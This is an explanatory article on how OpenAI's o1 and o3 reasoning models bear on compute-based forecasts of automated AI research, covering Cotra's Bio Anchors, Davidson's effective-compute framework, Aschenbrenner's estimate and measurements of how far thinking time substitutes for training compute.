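# How reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 changed estimates of the compute needed for automated AI research

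## What a compute requirement is and what o1 and o3 showed

Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence start from computation. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic it would take to train an AI with a given ability, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher, and then estimates when developers will have that much computation available. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Forecasters write the totals as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations, and they call a factor of ten an order of magnitude.

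The early estimates of this kind date from when language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improved mostly because developers trained larger ones on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which improved instead by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. With little extra training, it far outscored OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o in mathematics, science and programming. A stronger successor, o3, followed within months. Forecasters then had to decide whether their estimates of the computation needed still held.

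### From a requirement to a date

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce a model. Most of it has historically gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text and other data. Running the finished model also takes computation. Test-time compute is the amount the model uses on one task, and inference compute is the total over all tasks and all running copies.

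Training compute alone does not tell a forecaster how capable a model will be, because algorithms improve. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, deals with this by multiplication. Effective compute is physical compute times the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of a base year. If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one operation in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson splits the physical part into chip performance per dollar and dollars spent, which gives

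effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

A training requirement is the amount of effective compute estimated to be enough to train an AI with the stated ability. The forecast date is the year in which the largest training run reaches that amount.

In an example with invented round numbers, an AI that can do a certain job would take 1e32 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run of 2024 uses 1e26 FLOP, and algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, so effective compute in 2024 is 1e27 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the requirement. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the forecast date is 2034. If it grows by a full order of magnitude a year, the date is 2029. Half an order of magnitude a year is about the average speed in Davidson's simplest calculation, which ignores any help from AI itself. In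 that calculation, growth starts near 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to 0.4 once developers can no longer raise their share of the world's AI chips.

### Why a new algorithm normally leaves the requirement alone

Suppose that in 2024 someone finds a training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute. The requirement stays at 1e32 FLOP, because it describes what training would take with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute rises from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP and, growing at half an order of magnitude a year, reaches the requirement in 2032 instead of 2034.

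A forecaster could also reach 2032 by leaving the supply at 1e27 and cutting the requirement to 1e31. The two methods are equivalent in Open Philanthropy's framework. Using both would count the same discovery twice and give 2030. So when a published requirement falls after a new algorithm appears, it matters whether the forecaster has also changed the base year or credited the same gain to the supply.

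However, the forecast date may not change. The growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year already includes an allowance for better algorithms, and the new method may be the kind of discovery that allowance was meant to cover. Only gains beyond the allowance bring the date forward, so a forecaster could agree that o1 was a large advance without changing the forecast.

In other cases, the requirement itself should fall. If an AI did the job at 1e28 effective FLOP, an estimate of 1e32 would be wrong, whatever the algorithm. Weaker evidence can also justify a lower estimate by suggesting that the job is easier than the forecaster thought.

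The base year is also less exact than it seems. In Davidson's precise version, experts in 2020 receive the extra compute and have two to five years to experiment with it before designing the training run. OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, within that period. Experts with that much compute would arguably have found reasoning training on their own, in which case the requirement included the gain from the start.

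### Different targets

Compute requirements can differ by several orders of magnitude without contradicting each other, because they may be for different kinds of AI. The broadest target in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This is the official target of Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Davidson builds on.

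Full economic automation is a more exact target. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include any work a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so parts of a plumber's job count.

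Automating AI research is a narrower target than automating the whole economy. The AI has to do the work of an AI laboratory's staff, including choosing and interpreting experiments, but not jobs in other fields such as law. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, forecasts this kind of automation. Davidson assumes that AI can automate cognitive tasks in software and hardware research somewhat more easily than those in the wider economy. If so, an estimate of the compute needed to automate the whole economy is too high for research alone.

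Automated coding is narrower still, and it is easily confused with automated research because programming is such a visible part of the work. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that as AI takes over the programming, programming takes up a shrinking share of laboratory staff's time. Automation of messier, longer tasks could lag behind by many years. If that is right, the compute requirement for an automated coder is only a lower bound on the requirement for an automated researcher.

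Davidson also distinguishes between AI that can *perform* a task and AI that can *automate* it. Performing a task requires a capable enough AI, which depends mainly on training. Automating it also requires enough inference compute to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the task now. This second condition looked fairly easy to meet for chatbots that answered immediately. Davidson's simplest calculation assumes that enough copies become available soon after the AI is capable. His fuller model supported this as a reasonable simplification, but the assumption matters more for reasoning models.

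### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so the model can use more computation on a hard question only by writing more or trying several times. Models such as GPT-4o mostly went straight to an answer.

Reasoning training comes after pre-training and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The developer supplies problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training then makes it more likely to produce text like that in the successful attempts. OpenAI has not published its full training method, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to catch its own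 mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one was failing.

When someone asks the finished model a question, it writes a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this chain. The research group Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens the model produced by 10 to 20.

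OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed on 5 December 2024, the date of the system card in which OpenAI (2024) describes its safety testing. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. These are the scores that OpenAI published for the first two models beside those of GPT-4o, with one attempt per question on the two exams:

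| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad (% correct) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions (% correct) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI generally ran o1 at its highest test-time setting, so the scores mix the effect of better training with the effect of longer thinking. Another result from the same tests helps a little in separating them. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question, a rather crude way to use 64 times the computation. Reasoning training seems to be what made the extra thinking worthwhile, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that developers can substitute test-time compute for training in any model.

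The gains were also uneven. In OpenAI's comparisons, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. This matters a good deal for forecasts of automated research, because a lot of research has no known answer to check against.

o3's most striking early result was on a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for a preview of o3, against 5% for GPT-4o. With 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5%. At the lower setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 335,000 tokens; at the higher one, it made 1,024 attempts and wrote about 57 million. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the two settings cost roughly $26 and $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for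 a person. The comparison with GPT-4o needs some care because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025.

ARC Prize also concluded that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores. If so, that would be a problem for the method of effective compute. Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and that later discoveries reduce that amount. A discovery that no amount of compute could match with the old algorithms has no finite multiplier. But the conclusion is extrapolated from low scores between 2020 and 2024 on one test, which was chosen because language models did badly at it, and nobody has trained a GPT-4 large enough to check. ARC Prize mentions that a combination of low-compute competition programs scored 81% on another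 private set of the puzzles. Those programs were nowhere near automating research, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that o3 was close to doing so.

### Less training, or more computation for every task

A forecaster might conclude that advanced AI needs less training than people had thought. Epoch AI judged that the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, and that they gained about as much on several benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pre-training. If a modest extra stage of training can do that, an automated researcher may also need less training than earlier estimates suggested.

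The extra stage may not stay small. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and thinking time by another factor of ten, and that performance had kept rising. Epoch AI's figure of under 20% also covers o3. Another tenfold increase from near that level would make reasoning training about as large as pre-training, or larger. Further increases would then raise total training compute roughly in proportion.

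The opposite lesson comes from the cost of running the model. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, compares two ways to get better answers. Reasoning training is closer to a fixed cost that the developer pays once, while longer thinking adds a cost to every question. In Wiblin's account, going from almost no thinking time to about a minute was affordable, but the world does not have enough chips to extend it to ten or a hundred minutes for everyday use.

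Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run a million copies of a model that answers directly. If each task now takes 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and each token takes as much compute as before, the same chips do the work of only 50,000 to 100,000 copies. The compute needed to automate research has therefore risen, even though the compute needed to train an AI that can perform it may have fallen. A forecaster who models only training will miss the increase, while one who models both could reasonably arrive at much the same date for automated research as before.

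### The first reaction

Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved slightly earlier after the o3 announcement. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the expected date of the first general AI system moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031. On Manifold, where traders bet play money, a similar market went from 2030 to 2029. The Metaculus forecast had ranged between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so the new date was still within its earlier range. Users may already have expected something like o3. The Metaculus question also requires robotic skills, and o3's improvement in mathematics is little evidence of progress in those.

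Expectations for particular tests shifted more clearly. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and the o3 announcement came in the middle of that period. People who responded after the announcement were generally more optimistic about AI progress. By the end of 2024, o3's reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had already passed the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025.

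The one-year shift did not last. By the start of 2026, according to Wiblin, the Metaculus date had slipped from July 2031 to November 2033. Late in 2025, the news outlet The Information reported that Manifold traders gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2036, though Manifold hosts several such markets and this may not be the one that moved after o3. A later Metaculus listing in 2026 gave an earlier date, 8 November 2030. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months and found most of them too slow, including Todd's own. The faster progress that began in 2024 had continued, which was uncertain in early 2025.

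A crowd forecast of this sort gives a year but no compute figure. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, moving the date by one year corresponds to about a factor of three in effective compute. If it grows by a full order of magnitude a year, the factor is ten. An earlier date could reflect a lower compute requirement, a larger supply or faster growth, so only estimates that state a requirement can show how it changed.

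## Cotra's Bio Anchors estimate and its rereading in 2026

Most later estimates build on or argue with Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra set out in *Forecasting TAI (transformative AI) with biological anchors* (2020). In 2020 nobody had trained an AI close to that level, so Cotra had no past training run to scale up from. She started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, and estimated how much computation it would take to train a comparable system using 2020 algorithms.

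### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 1e15 operations a second. She assumes the AI would need ten times as many, because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than the brain. She measures time in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person would in one second, which for text is three or four words.

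Existing neural networks have a fairly steady ratio between the operations they perform and their parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From this ratio Cotra infers that the AI would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of connections in a human brain. Larger networks also need more examples to learn from, which gives

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each example takes up or, more exactly, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word.

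Cotra works through the small case of an AI that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. People need hours to do this, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that a network with 3e9 parameters, running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, would be large enough, which puts it between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Such a network needs about 6.5e10 examples. Multiplying the number of examples by H and by the FLOP per subjective second gives roughly 2e25 FLOP.

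For transformative AI, H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so judging whether one model learns better than another might take about as long. Cotra therefore split the brain-based estimate into three versions with different horizons, and added three anchors that use biology in other ways:

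| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
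| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The medium-horizon anchor has 35% of the weight on each side, so the middle of the combined distribution is near 3e34 FLOP. These medians come from full probability distributions, so multiplying the central values in the formula does not reproduce them exactly.

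The lifetime figure shows how much judgement went into the anchors. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then removed most of the low end of the distribution, arguing that some company would already have built a transformative AI if it took so little compute, and this raised the median another tenfold.

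Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) summarises the other half of the forecast, which estimates when developers could afford such a training run. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and the chance of a date before 2030 was about 8%.

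### Where longer thinking would enter

Cotra's formula has no term for how long the trained AI thinks about a task. F, the compute the AI uses per subjective second, is based on estimates for the human brain and stays near 1e16 FLOP. An AI that thinks for an hour uses 3,600 times as much compute as one that thinks for a second, but the formula has no way to account for training a smaller model and compensating with longer thinking. The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate total training compute directly and include no figure for running the model.

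Yet in discussing H, Cotra came close to describing reasoning training four years before o1. People often reach a difficult decision through a series of short steps they could put into words. Cotra suggested that developers might train a model to carry out such steps, let it chain many of them together, and then train it to imitate the result of the whole slow process. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in essentially this way. A problem that seemed to need long training examples would then need only short ones. Cotra thought such methods were more likely to reduce the horizon to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and that a more accurate forecasting model would shift weight towards short horizons over time.

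o1 could lower the Bio Anchors compute requirement by shifting weight from the medium horizon to the short one. The median requirements for the two horizons differ by about three and a half orders of magnitude, far more than any direct estimate of o1's gain.

It is hard to judge how much of that shift o1 justifies. In reasoning training, the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end of an attempt. A 10,000-word attempt lasts about three quarters of an hour in subjective time, which is already a medium horizon. But this stage made up only a small part of the training of the first reasoning models. Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take nearly all the training compute, with a little extra practice afterward, and o1 roughly fits that description. Later models will fit it less well if developers have to keep enlarging the reinforcement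 learning stage and filling it with longer tasks.

### Cotra's own revisions

By August 2022 Cotra's median had moved ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. The most important reason she gave in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, and scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting AIs could speed up the field and soon automate the rest. She expected this to take a smaller model and a shorter horizon. An AI that writes code can also work on tasks similar to those it saw in training, so it may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does.

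Cotra also gave substantial weight to a new anchor, based on scaling up language models until they are roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with about 32 seconds for the typical short-horizon case, and this difference alone reduces the formula's estimate of training compute by a factor of 32. She expected developers to add some reinforcement learning to such a model, using many orders of magnitude less data than the original training. OpenAI made o1 in broadly this way, so the 2022 revision may have already accounted for part of what o1 later showed.

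Cotra also revised her estimate of the supply of compute, finding that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, however, indicated that training data should grow in proportion to model size, faster than she had assumed. Because she fixes model size first, more data per parameter meant that training would require more compute.

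In 2022, Cotra changed both the compute requirement and the date. She gave the reasons for the change and her new probabilities, but no new overall median in FLOP. The 2040 date was her own judgement rather than an output of the original model. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts has separate entries for Bio Anchors (2052) and Cotra (2040).

All of this came before reasoning models. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in October 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Cotra said she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote task "probably in the early 2030s". That is several years earlier than her 2022 median for automating AI research, a much easier target.

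Cotra has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year at 10%, which some other forecasters found rather high. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Cotra had expected that figure to reach 24 hours by December. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) therefore kept the 10% and called full automation much more likely within three to five years. Her argument is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and neither forecast includes an estimate of the compute needed for training. Since o1, Cotra has moved her forecast for automated AI research earlier without restating how much compute she thinks it requires.

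### Growth in effective compute

Cotra's median of 2050 now looks far too late to most forecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) that the forecast had good premises but missed by about twenty years because of growth rates. His figures come from John Crox, who reran Davidson's later model in 2025 with measurements by Epoch AI.

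| Growth factor per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest training run | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 comes from dividing the other two figures in its column. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the increasing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at 200%. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

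Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast. Her chief source was an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has built. Alexander thinks she should have assumed a faster one, because later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

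Errors in a growth rate compound. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and from there to 3e34 is eleven and a half orders of magnitude. At a growth factor of 3.6 a year the journey takes 21 years and ends in about 2041. At 10.7 it takes 11 years and ends in 2031. (Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow.)

Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, had pointed out part of the problem earlier. Cotra entered some of the growth rates as single values but gave the requirement a distribution covering well over ten orders of magnitude. Most of her uncertainty was therefore in the requirement, while the mistake Alexander identifies was in the growth rates.

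### Was the 2024 jump too small to matter?

Alexander sees only two sharp bends in the history of AI progress. The first, around 2010, was in the size of training runs. The second, around 2024, was in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and he connects it with test-time compute. He thinks the second bend cannot be a major cause of Cotra's error, because it was in a quantity she was not measuring and was probably too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

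The size of the early gain mostly supports him. If reasoning training helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, as Epoch AI estimated for several benchmarks, it was equivalent to 1.8 years of growth in effective compute at Cotra's rate, or about one year at the measured rate. Both are small compared with an error of twenty years.

Between 2020 and 2025, the gap between the assumed and measured growth rates added up to about 2.4 orders of magnitude, so a further order of magnitude from reasoning models is not negligible. Some of that gain may already be included in the table, since Alexander does not say how much of the threefold yearly improvement came from reasoning training. If reasoning models permanently sped up progress instead of producing a single jump, their effect would keep growing, and the first year's gain would understate it.

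Critics of Alexander's review make roughly this last argument. They estimate that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, and that longer thinking helped make up the difference. They see this as the kind of change that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, predicted when he rejected Bio Anchors and said some new approach would make its calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that nothing so drastic has happened and that scaling has mostly stayed predictable. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new approach, but the critics are right that a forecaster who watched only training compute would have missed some of the progress.

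Alexander is right that Cotra was not measuring thinking time, but less clearly right about the consequences. Cotra had a variable for the horizon, and had named chained reasoning as something that could shorten it.

### Can a better date vindicate the requirement?

Another reply to Alexander is that he excused the wrong part. These critics say that extrapolating prices and spending is comparatively easy, and that the hard part was estimating how much compute the AI would need. They think Cotra had no solid basis for that estimate, and that averaging over anchors as strange as the total computation of prehistoric worms only disguised this.

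Alexander defends the estimate by arguing that its extreme anchors cancel out. He says that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. He also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, which fits current expectations. He concedes that the result of the averaging may have been luck.

The date of 2030 is weak evidence about Cotra's requirement. It comes from Davidson's model, which has its own requirement and lets AI speed up AI research, and it matches forecasters' current expectations, not an observed event. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, the date would be weak evidence about the requirement, because at the measured growth rate very different requirements give similar dates. Starting from 1e23 FLOP in 2020, effective compute reaches the short-horizon median of 1e31 in about 2028, the medium-horizon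 median in 2031 and the long-horizon median of 1e38 in about 2035. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million, but their dates differ by only seven years. At Cotra's slower rate the dates would be more than twelve years apart, so correcting the growth rate improves the forecast but makes it a weaker test of the anchors.

Alexander also argues from task length. AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and are progressing through tasks that take hours, without having become AGI, so he concludes that the shortest horizon is ruled out. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a model may learn to do long tasks from short examples. Cotra listed this as one reason the horizon might turn out to be short. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do a day's programming, that seems to favour the short-horizon anchor,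 and therefore a compute requirement well below 3e34 FLOP.

The critics have not shown that the requirement was wrong either, since the growth rate alone can make a date too early or too late. Testing the requirement means checking what AI can do at a given level of effective compute. If Epoch AI's growth rates held through 2026, the largest training runs of that year were equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is past the lifetime anchor's median, yet AI has not transformed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, which counts slightly against an anchor that Cotra doubted. The short-horizon anchor can be tested the same way in about 2028. If AI can do all of the work of AI research by then, 3e34 FLOP will have been more than 1,000 times too high for that target.

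Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of the estimate in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which is to set limits on the date. Epoch AI similarly calls Cotra's approach a soft upper bound, since training one enormous model is a brute-force method and someone may find one that needs less compute. Reasoning training could be such a method, and its success would not count against Bio Anchors read as an upper bound. But an upper bound does not show how far below it the true requirement lies, or how much o1 lowered that requirement.

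## Estimates of how far thinking time can replace training

Bio Anchors gives one compute requirement for each anchor. If longer thinking can make up for less training, several combinations of training and thinking time would be enough, from a heavily trained model that answers quickly to a lightly trained one that thinks longer about each task. The tradeoff depends on the exchange rate, meaning how many times more test-time compute it takes to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, and on how much training compute a developer can replace at that rate before extra thinking stops helping. Researchers had estimated both numbers before o1 was released.

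### Exchange rates from before o1

Later discussions mostly start from work that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published at Epoch AI in 2023. They examined techniques that shift computation between training a model and running it. A developer can train a smaller model on more data than usual, which costs more at first but makes every later answer cheaper. Pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a network, has a similar effect. In the other direction, a game-playing program can search through more possible moves before it chooses one, and a language model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their estimates of how far each technique can go, in orders of magnitude:

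| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

Their rule of thumb was that a technique saves about one order of magnitude of either training or test-time compute in return for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. The exception is problems whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests. For these, a developer can usefully apply a million times more test-time compute and reduce training compute by a factor of a thousand. Each order of magnitude saved in training then requires two of test-time compute, which is a worse ratio, but the total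 saving is much larger.

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no estimate for chain of thought, the technique closest to what o1 does. In 2023 a model either wrote out its reasoning or did not, so they could not vary the amount of reasoning. Anyone who applied their rule of thumb to o1 was using a rule based on other techniques.

A board game gives a cleaner measurement. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The training used the AlphaZero method, which combines a network's initial evaluation of a position with a search through possible continuations. The search always had 64 steps during training. Jones then varied it from 1 to 512 steps for networks trained on a nine-by-nine board.

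A network trained with a tenth of the compute played equally well when given about fifteen times as much test-time compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. This rate held until the search was down to a single step and test-time compute could not be reduced further.

Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that thinking only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that could arise. Replacing training with thinking therefore makes more sense for someone with one problem to solve than for someone with a billion, who would have to repeat the thinking for each one.

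The figure may not carry over well to language models. Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, and Jones's largest training runs used around 1e17 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train the leading language models of 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's automated researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used Jones's rate in a forecast of automated AI research in June 2024, three months before the release of o1-preview. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that AI could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027.

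He expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, roughly as much as it grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and argued that a second jump of that size would probably be enough. This implies a requirement of about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, though he did not derive a training requirement as Cotra had. The estimate also depends on "unhobbling", his term for improvements that let a model use abilities it already has.

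Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that speed, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of thought, while millions of tokens equal several months of work. The difference is about four orders of magnitude. If language models followed a relationship like the one Jones found in the board game Hex, he wrote, this increase in thinking "might be equivalent to" three orders of magnitude of pre-training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Jones's rate would give about 3.4, so he rounded down.

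Aschenbrenner's estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in thinking compute might match a 1,000-fold increase in training compute depended on two conditions, though people sometimes quote it as a measurement. Models would have to learn to think usefully for that long, which he said they could not yet do, and a rate from a board game would have to hold for language.

He also left the three orders of magnitude out of his total of five, because he thought unhobbling was too hard to put on the same scale. If he had treated longer thinking as a full substitute for training, only two orders of magnitude would have remained, and at his growth rate the forecast date would have been more than two years earlier. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its own errors. When o1 did roughly that, he had no reason to lower his requirement,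 because his forecast already relied on something like it.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Reasoning models let researchers look for a trade-off between thinking time and training compute in language models themselves. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) did this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best in each group used to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Those trained with about 1e25 FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 1e24 used 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14.4, or about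 1.2 orders of magnitude.

The corrected figure is almost exactly Jones's rate, though probably partly by luck. Jones counted computation and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, and each token takes more computation in a larger model. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments suggested, a model with ten times the training compute uses about three times as much compute per token. The lightly trained models would then need only four or five times as much test-time compute, so replacing training with thinking would take less compute than the token counts imply. The groups also mix models of different designs and release dates, so part of the gap may have little to do with training compute.

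Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, an extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. But on tau2-bench, which tests customer conversations and tool use, the smaller model gained more from longer thinking.

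Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more from each extra token of thinking on the harder tests, and concluded that thinking replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks. The finding seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a lightly trained model gains less from each extra token on hard problems, thinking is a poor replacement for training there, and the two work better together.

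The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its paper *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

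AISI sums this up as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round figures rise faster than the fitted exponents predict. A forty-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so the exponents would take the count from thousands to tens of millions rather than billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, so the figure for a week may reflect a few tasks that used unusually many tokens. For a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour of human work.

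These results suggest that long tasks require a minimum number of tokens, which AISI attributes to the work itself and not just to inefficient agents. The minimum may fall as models improve. The results don't show how much thinking time would replace a given amount of training, because the successful run that used the fewest tokens could come from any model, whatever its training.

AISI also found that a larger token budget can partly substitute for a newer model. When it raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of new models.

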